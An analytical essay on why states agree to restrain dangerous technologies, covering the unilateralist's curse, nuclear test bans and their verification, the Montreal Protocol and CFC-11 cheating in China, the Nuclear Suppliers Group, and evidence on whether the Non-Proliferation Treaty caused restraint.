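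This evidence helps explain Iraq's behaviour, but Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that Iraq and the United States would have avoided war in 2003 without the trade-off. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme that March, and the United States invaded anyway. Their figure of almost 40 percent is the share of all military spending over two centuries that went into the arms races they discuss, so it doesn't show how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

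Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the INF Treaty talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not safely accept them at its own sites. Monitoring the factory gate at Votkinsk gave it enough information with much less risk. A neutral inspectorate could also help, but only if both sides trust it to keep their secrets. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not trust it.

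### The unilateralist's curse

A different problem arises when many actors could each take a dangerous step alone. Suppose each of n actors decides independently and has a chance p of going ahead. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with five actors and 63 percent with 100. The chance also grows over time. If five actors each have a 1 percent chance of going ahead every year, independent of earlier years, the chance of at least one breach within ten years is about 40 percent.

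*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone wants what is best for the world. In its model, each actor estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the actor who most overestimates the project determines whether it goes ahead. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the typical error is 1. A single actor then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, but with four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

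Bostrom and colleagues give the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat as an example. In 1939 he realised that fission might lead to a bomb and at first told nobody, but he confided in colleagues after war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project. This seems doubtful, because a paper published that April by Joliot-Curie's group in France had already prompted official interest in Britain. The group's decision to publish is a better example, though honest disagreement about the common good was only part of the reason for it, because the group also had its own interests at stake.

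The formula gives the wrong answer when the actors' decisions are not independent. If 100 laboratories rely on the same risk assessment, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If all of them always decide alike, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 63 percent to 1 percent, the same as for a single laboratory. If they form ten groups that each think alike, it is about 10 percent. But if the shared assessment is wrong, many laboratories may go ahead at once. Rivalry can raise the odds that someone goes ahead, since a laboratory may be more tempted to start when others stop and it has a chance to be first.

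Actors also differ in how likely they are to go ahead. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance of going ahead and one has a 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 55 percent, nearly all of it due to that one laboratory. Persuading it to stop would help far more than making the other 99 more careful. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges in a footnote that real actors will often have different starting beliefs and overlapping information.

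Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone tempted to act alone should ask why others who could have done the same have not. In one version of their model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 1, the size of a typical error, rather than zero. Actors can also share their evidence, vote or defer to an existing authority. They cite the gene-splicing pause of 1974, when scientists waited until they could decide together.

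Critics reply that people who defied the majority have often done good, as the title of one online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, suggests. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of conformity, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues with access would probably have kept secret. But they answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is also much weaker when society cannot correct a mistake, such as releasing an organism that nobody could recall once it had spread.

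The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block an agreement. If each of 190 states has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that at least one will object is 85 percent. This helps explain why negotiations that require consensus, such as those on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, often stall.

### Every actor or the total effort

How much damage one holdout does depends on the kind of benefit that restraint provides. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, Anomaly (2009) explains that Barrett sorts global public goods, which are benefits available to every country once they exist, by whose effort they require. A single capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating polio is a "weakest link" good because every country must succeed. Slowing climate change depends on "aggregate effort", so the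 world can make progress even if Monaco does nothing.

Suppose nine of ten equally large countries fully comply with an agreement and the tenth does nothing. They achieve 90 percent of the goal if it depends on total effort, but none of it if it is a weakest-link good, which depends on the country that does the least. Preventing mirror bacteria is close to the weakest-link case, since one laboratory could create an organism that spreads everywhere. Reducing the risk of laboratory accidents depends more on total effort, because halving the number of dangerous experiments roughly halves the chance of an escape.

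The incentives differ too. Once every other country has eliminated polio, the last one has a strong reason to finish, so eradication resembles an assurance game. When a good depends on the total effort of all countries, each is tempted to leave the work to others. A ban on a valuable technology can combine the worst features of both, because a single holdout may cause the harm and also gain the technology's benefits.

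The distinction is less sharp when harm depends on chance. Even for mirror bacteria, if only five independent laboratories could make them instead of 100, the chance of a breach in the earlier example would fall from 63 percent to 5 percent. An incomplete agreement could therefore prevent much of the risk.

Barrett has also studied catastrophes that strike once the world crosses some threshold. His *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016) uses game theory to show that rational players can sometimes guarantee a disaster they all want to avoid. Uncertainty about the threshold is one reason. Suppose a country gains 5 from one more unit of a risky activity and loses 100 in a catastrophe. If it knows that this unit will trigger the catastrophe, it will stop. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next 100 units, the extra unit adds only a 1 percent risk, an expected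 loss of 1, so the country goes ahead. Other countries can make the same calculation until their combined activity causes the catastrophe. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012) describes how such uncertainty can lead states to propose a weak target, pledge less than it requires and then do even less than they pledged.

### What the models leave out

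These games are much simpler than international politics, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate. The games start with fixed choices and payoffs, but governments first have to negotiate what to limit. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before enforcement becomes an issue, and that each wants the best terms for itself. The United States and Russia, for example, might both gain from a successor to New START but still disagree about whether it should cover short-range weapons.

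In the models, each country is also a single player with fixed aims. Real governments are often divided, as Nixon's was over multiple-warhead missiles. A new leader can abandon a predecessor's agreement, as Trump did with the Iran deal, and rivals who expect this have less reason to value future rounds. But Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. In an earlier article, Coe and Vaynman gave domestic politics a smaller role, arguing that hawks can block agreements mainly because the monitoring that would satisfy them is too dangerous for the other side to accept.

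The model also leaves out norms. Scientists in 1974 cared what their colleagues thought, and Jervis notes that states can lose prestige by exploiting others. A theorist can represent this by lowering T, the payoff for cheating. But adjusting T after the fact can make the model fit almost any outcome, so the payoffs are useful for prediction only if there is independent evidence for them. Lowering T also assumes that people weigh the norm against what they would gain by cheating, when some may never consider breaking the rule.

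Honest error may be the most serious omission, because in the repeated game one detected breach ends cooperation permanently. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never wrongly accuses a state that complies. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, though a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement that ends at the first alarm has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years, even if nobody cheats. Waiting for alarms in two consecutive years would raise that chance to over 95 percent, but it would also give a real cheat at least one more year.

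## Must every country join?

Some treaties have worked without every country joining, and wide membership has not always been enough. This record only partly supports critics of restraint, who often conclude that a country should hold back only if every other country does, because a single holdout can sometimes do all the damage. A 1963 treaty sharply cut radioactive fallout although France and China did not join, and nearly all nuclear testing has stopped under a 1996 treaty that is still not in force. Every country joined the agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals, but factories in China broke it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has 75 members, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

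### The partial test ban of 1963

By the end of 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded more than 400 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth. The three governments had spent years discussing a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. Each could detect a test in the air from its debris, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven.

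In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for banning the tests they could detect without inspectors. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. It allows underground explosions if the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders.

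France and China refused to sign. France was still building its arsenal, China was a year away from its first bomb, and both thought the treaty would protect the lead of countries that had already done their testing. They carried out more than 60 further tests in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the three nuclear powers that had joined had been responsible for most of the fallout, and they moved their tests underground. Testing had nearly doubled the level of radioactive carbon in the air, which peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell. Fallout depends on the total number and size of explosions, so the French and Chinese tests reduced the benefit of the ban without eliminating it.

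Other countries eventually got a commitment from France even though it didn't sign the treaty. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973. France ignored the proceedings but announced in 1974 that it would test only underground, and the court ruled that its public statements were legally binding. China made a similar promise in 1986. Neither France nor China has joined the treaty, but both now abide by it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

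The ban did much less to slow the arms race, and its largest gap was that it let members test underground. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, points out that the nuclear powers went on testing underground to develop new weapons. The three original members carried out more than a thousand such tests. India and Pakistan, which had both signed the treaty, later became nuclear powers without breaking it, because they too tested underground.

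### Nine missing ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to close that gap by banning nuclear explosions everywhere, but its drafters made it unusually hard to bring into force. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that forty-four named states must ratify it first, all members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a rule of this kind because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

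The rule gave each of the 44 a veto. India objected to it and blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021). Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads.

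By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing to run it. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia remains a signatory but in 2023 revoked its 2000 ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, as Kommersant reported.

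The total number of ratifications is a poor guide to how close the treaty is to taking effect. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) counted 157 ratifications, including 36 of the 44 required for the treaty to take effect. Since then 22 more states have ratified overall, most recently Tonga, but only 35 of the required 44 are now in place because Russia withdrew its ratification.

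Even so, testing has almost stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996, but the CTBTO counts only ten occasions since then. India and Pakistan account for four of them, all in May 1998, and North Korea for the other six. The United States last tested in 1992, and China and France in 1996. Russia has not tested since the Soviet Union's last explosion in 1990.

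### Listening for explosions

The treaty's sensor network has not had to wait for the missing ratifications. It will have 337 stations and laboratories, and more than 90 percent of them are working. They use four methods:

- Seismometers record waves travelling through the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different patterns.
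- Underwater microphones pick up explosions in the oceans.
- Infrasound detectors pick up sound waves too low for people to hear.
- Air samplers collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

Within hours of a suspected explosion, the centre in Vienna combines the data and sends signatories an estimate of its time, place, depth and size. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. After the first, in 2006, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that had drifted across the Pacific. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still operates the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna.

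The network can detect an explosion as small as 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (Floyd, 2026). A country might conceal a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Inspectors could look for evidence of a suspected test at the site, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, but the CTBTO cannot conduct a real one until the nine states ratify.

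### Would the United States test again?

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

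In February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, suggested otherwise. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ready to match alleged secret low-yield tests by China and Russia, though Trump had yet to decide when. Yeaw's main evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020, which he said was an explosion, probably set off in a cavity to muffle it. China denied the allegation. The CTBTO found nothing that looked like a nuclear test, and researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site. But Floyd acknowledged the 500-ton detection limit, and Yeaw called a treaty "a fig leaf" if it could not catch small tests.

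A month later Thomas DiNanno, who had criticised New START on similar grounds, told senators that officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported that he did not rule out underground explosions. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the charge went off in a large cavity about 300 metres down, which imitates the method Yeaw accused China of using. It added that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

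Russia has said it will test only if the United States does so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), and its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated in November that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium. This threat gives the United States a reason not to test first. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) said other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so China probably has more to learn from new ones.

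This restraint can hold without a treaty in force, but only if each government believes that the others are also holding back. Yeaw's argument, which would end that belief, is based on a tremor that nobody else has been able to identify. Floyd has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together.

### Trade and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. A country that continued making CFCs would have kept the income while every country shared the damage. It might also have attracted factories from countries that had stopped.

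The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade with countries that did not join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from those countries. From 1993 they also could not export CFCs to them or buy listed products containing CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the agreement was exempt only if it proved that it kept to the protocol's limits.

The cost of staying out therefore grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country would save 10 by continuing to use CFCs, but would lose trade worth 30 if every other country were a member. If members account for a fifth of that trade, the country loses only 6 and stays out. Once they account for more than a third, it does better to join. The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the penalty was substantial from the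 start. Barrett explains the protocol's success in much this way, as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to something like an assurance game.

South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it also exported cars and appliances, and it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Taiwan could not join because of its disputed status, but it followed the limits anyway to protect its exports.

The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer members covered their costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such a fund, and both joined within two years of its creation. When Timor-Leste ratified the protocol in September 2009, every country in the world had joined.

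The trade rules worked under favourable conditions. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for most uses, so joining was not very expensive. Customs officers could also recognise a refrigerator and check what was in it. Similar rules would be weaker if the forbidden technology were worth more than the trade at stake, or if nobody could tell which goods had been made with it.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

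All members had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which falls as the gas slowly breaks down, had been falling much more slowly since 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some CFC-11, but not enough to explain the rise, so someone was probably making it again.

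Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted making insulating foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Monitoring stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island had also recorded sharp rises in CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. A second team of scientists ran models of the wind backwards and traced much of the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated in 2019 that the region was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The monitoring network had too few stations to locate the rest.

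Chinese officials at first said the illegal production they had found was too small to explain the measurements. But they raided factories and tightened controls on the raw materials, and in 2020 a court sent the owner of a foam company to prison. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level.

China had been a member since 1991, and the protocol's fund had promised it $150 million to close its CFC plants. Membership did not stop some companies from cheating, and nobody outside China noticed for about five years. But it probably made the problem easier to correct. China had a legal duty to act, the other members could raise the matter at their regular meetings, and the government did not have a policy of making CFC-11 that it needed to defend. The other members did not have to threaten China's trade.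 Outsiders had far less success with Biopreparat, where the government itself was cheating.

### The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires members to help victims and clean up contaminated land, according to VNA's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

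More than a third of the world's states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it covers none of the more than 12,000 warheads that exist. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed it, and neither have the NATO countries that rely on American weapons for protection. Nearly all the members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so for them the new treaty mainly adds duties such as refusing to host another country's weapons.

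More states support the treaty than have joined it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2023) counted 139 states as supporters in September 2023, partly from their votes at the UN, and 43 as opponents. Supporters say they never expected the nuclear powers to sign early. They hope to make the weapons disreputable, as campaigners did with landmines, so that banks stop financing the manufacturers and voters in countries allied with nuclear powers object to hosting the weapons. This may happen in time, but only six states joined in the three years after that count, and the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. So far the treaty is evidence that most governments want a ban, but not that the nuclear powers have shown restraint.

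### Bound, deterred or denied

These cases suggest that an agreement can prevent a harm without every country joining, as long as every actor able to cause it is bound by a promise that others can check, deterred from acting, or denied the means. Tonga's ratification made no practical difference to nuclear testing because Tonga could not have tested a bomb. The ozone agreement needed far more members because any country with a modest chemical industry could make CFCs. When harm accumulates gradually, as it does from fallout, restraining only the largest contributors prevents most of it.

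The list of capable actors also changes. The United States and Russia could leave China out of their nuclear treaties while its arsenal was small, but the growth of that arsenal became one of the American reasons for not renewing New START. An agreement among the few countries that have a capability today needs a way to include or restrain those that acquire it later.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

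Supplier controls can hold countries back without their consent. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, seven exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on common rules. France took part, although it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group now has 48 members and makes decisions by consensus. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws because the group is not a treaty organisation.

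The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists of goods whose export its members control. The first covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges. Since 1992 members have agreed not to sell these to a country without nuclear weapons unless it accepts international inspection of all its nuclear material. The second covers dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and strong alloys, which Iraq had bought from European companies for its secret programme. When one member refuses a sale of these goods, it tells the others, who agree not to make a similar sale without consulting it first. Without this rule, a buyer refused by one supplier could try the next, and each supplier would fear losing business to a less careful competitor.

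Refusing to supply nuclear technology can delay a country, but it seldom stops a determined one for good. India lost most foreign nuclear help after 1974 and built its own reactors, although it later ran short of uranium for them. Pakistan evaded the controls with stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought through front companies. A. Q. Khan's network then became a supplier, and had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Supplier countries that don't join can therefore undermine the controls, though there are usually fewer suppliers than buyers to persuade. In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to close this gap by ordering every state to control such exports.

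Many developing countries regard the group as an unfair cartel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, but the group, which most of them do not belong to, decides what its members may sell them. They see those members keeping advanced technology, and in some cases nuclear weapons, for themselves. American controls on AI chips have drawn a similar complaint. Members reply that no country has a duty to sell, that the treaty requires inspections on nuclear exports, and that a buyer that accepts inspections can get most of what it needs for power stations.

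That reply became harder to defend in 2008, when the United States urged the group to exempt India from its main condition and the group agreed. India could now buy reactors and fuel while staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeping its military plants closed to inspectors. Supporters pointed out that India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection in return. But India had kept the bomb and still received much the same trade as countries that had given it up. China has since blocked India's application to join the group, arguing that members should belong to the treaty. It has also sold Pakistan reactors that many other members think the group's rules forbid.

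The exemption makes supplier controls harder to defend as a neutral safety rule, though it does not show that they fail to slow proliferation. The controls rely on many governments outside the supplier group to stop smugglers, and those governments have less reason to help if the largest suppliers relax the rules for their friends.

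## Did the agreements cause the restraint?

Nearly every country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons still has none. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it appears, because most of those countries may never have wanted the bomb. Suppose 100 countries with no interest in a weapon sign a treaty against it. Ten others want the weapon and do not sign, and five of them build it. Half the non-members then have the weapon and no member does, even though the treaty changed no country's plans. Social scientists call this a selection problem, because the countries chose whether to join.

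### Easy treaties and demanding ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* against what they called the managerial school. Scholars of that school had found that states usually comply with treaties and seldom face punishment for breaking them. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen change, and thought consultation and aid would work better than sanctions.

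Downs and colleagues accepted the finding that governments usually comply with treaties, but not the conclusion that punishment therefore matters little. They imagined a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in two districts and counts the mistakes. One district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, but she finds no difference and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music, however, and governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy for them to keep.

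Downs and colleagues judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. That baseline can't be observed, so the researchers suggested estimating it from the situation at signing or the trend beforehand. By this standard the SALT agreements were shallow. SALT II allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The INF Treaty and START I were deeper, but the researchers hesitated to count even these as clear successes, because the Soviet political system whose plans served as the baseline no longer existed.

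In theory, deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In one model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get larger. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent. Trade history fits this pattern. Governments used sanctions only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whereas its successor, the World Trade Organization, has deeper commitments and approves retaliation unless every member objects.

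The Washington Naval Treaty had no comparable enforcement. Downs and colleagues consider it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Their most dramatic example of noncompliance, the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Still, the cruisers suggest that the limits prevented navies from lawfully building ships they wanted, whereas a treaty that nobody breaks may not have required anything difficult.

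### Comparing similar countries inside and outside the treaty

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the selection problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a 2016 study. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains their method and its limits. Six of 13 earlier statistical studies had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

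Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its characteristics. They then matched observations of members with observations of non-members that were similar on this estimate and other factors. In the example of the 100 uninterested countries, this method would leave out most of the members, because no country like them stayed outside the treaty. Among the matched observations, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member had a 1.14 percent chance, about one sixth as high.

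The method can only match countries on what researchers can measure, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. CSIS distinguishes countries that never wanted nuclear weapons, countries that wanted them but joined under pressure, and countries whose later leaders regretted joining. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three look alike in the data. Researchers also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. Because so few countries have built a bomb, recoding one or two cases can change a result.

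Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured factor would have to matter a great deal to reverse their finding. Countries' hidden nuclear ambitions could also bias the estimate. The treaty will look more effective than it is if the countries that most want the bomb stay out, and less effective if some of them join as cover, as Iraq arguably did.

Comparing members with non-members also misses any benefit that reaches both. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow argues that states become more likely to comply the longer they see few violations, and less likely when they see others cheating. He finds support for this in data on members' weapons programmes and in Japan's internal debates about building a bomb. If he is right, the treaty may also have reassured some non-members by keeping their neighbours from arming, and the comparison would understate its effect.

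### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy told a news conference that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Four countries had them then. SIPRI (2026) counts nine today, an increase of only five in 63 years.

Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for measuring what the treaty achieved. He was arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to make the alternative sound frightening. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as saying there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful". The governments then agreed only on the partial ban of 1963. The rapid spread he feared still did not happen, so either the later treaty prevented it or he had overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb.

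Alliances are one rival explanation. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that protection, and gave it up after the United States threatened to withdraw support. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, during the dispute. Taiwan had already ratified the treaty when it worked towards a bomb, and American pressure stopped it twice. In both cases, American pressure probably did more than the treaty to prevent a bomb.

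Cost explains some decisions too. Sweden dropped its plans for a bomb in the 1960s partly because it would have taken money from conventional forces. But Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer and still built bombs, and CSIS notes that dozens of states now have the money and skill to do so. Cost therefore matters mainly when a country sees little need for the weapon.

Military threats have a mixed record. Israel's 2007 air strike ended a reactor project in Syria, but its 1981 strike on Iraq was followed by a larger secret programme.

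Cooperation between the superpowers may also explain the restraint. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both of them, and Coe and Vaynman argue that they used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep their own allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. CSIS replies that the treaty has outlasted the Cold War by decades and that Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s. But those two countries are weak evidence that the treaty worked, because they had already abandoned their nuclear ambitions and accepted inspections when they joined.

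These explanations partly depend on the treaty. Without it, South Korea's programme would not have broken a promise, and governments would have had less evidence to justify sanctions against Iran. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down by making secret programmes easier to expose and giving powerful countries grounds to act. The size of this effect is unknown, and it would shrink if those countries stopped acting.

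### Technologies abandoned without a treaty

States and companies have also given up technologies when no treaty required it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes some candidate cases from a larger collection. Some are long delays. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries, for example, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others are deliberate decisions. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust.

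Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Only ten countries, including South Africa, have built a bomb, so roughly 70 percent of these programmes ended without one. That 70 percent includes programmes that governments only considered and others, like Iraq's, that stopped because the government lost a war.

Many of the technologies may have been abandoned simply because they were bad. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles made it unnecessary. Teller's bomb would have destroyed far more than any military target required. Maas accepts that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some cases, but argues that people too readily assume this explanation in hindsight. He attributes other cases to bureaucratic rivalry or political instability, and a few to real concern about risk, treaty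 commitments or public opinion. He adds that people underestimate how often restraint occurs because they remember failures of arms control and forget the machines that were never built.

The point about memory is fair, but a list of abandoned technologies cannot show how common restraint is without a list of the dangerous technologies that people went on to build. Some entries are also weak evidence. Verfassungsblog credits treaties with ending the weather-modification programmes of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before the treaty against hostile weather modification opened for signature. Historians have also disputed the essay's example of a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, since the shoguns restricted guns without abolishing them and faced few foreign enemies. The list is better evidence that technologies are not inevitable than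 that people can give up the ones they most want.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which the rewards were clearly large. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that. Nobody has deployed it, and for years climate scientists and campaigners discouraged even research. The taboo depended heavily on a few respected people. After the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within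 two years. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer, but in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund some small ones.

Nuclear power spread widely, but public fear led some countries to restrict it. Italy banned it, and in the United States, according to Korzekwa, safety rules raised construction costs tenfold. Until about 1970, reactors had become cheaper with each doubling of capacity, as new technologies usually do. Costs then began to rise, and companies built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry.

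In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in ordinary trials. Ethics boards enforce this caution, which grew out of public anger at past abuses.

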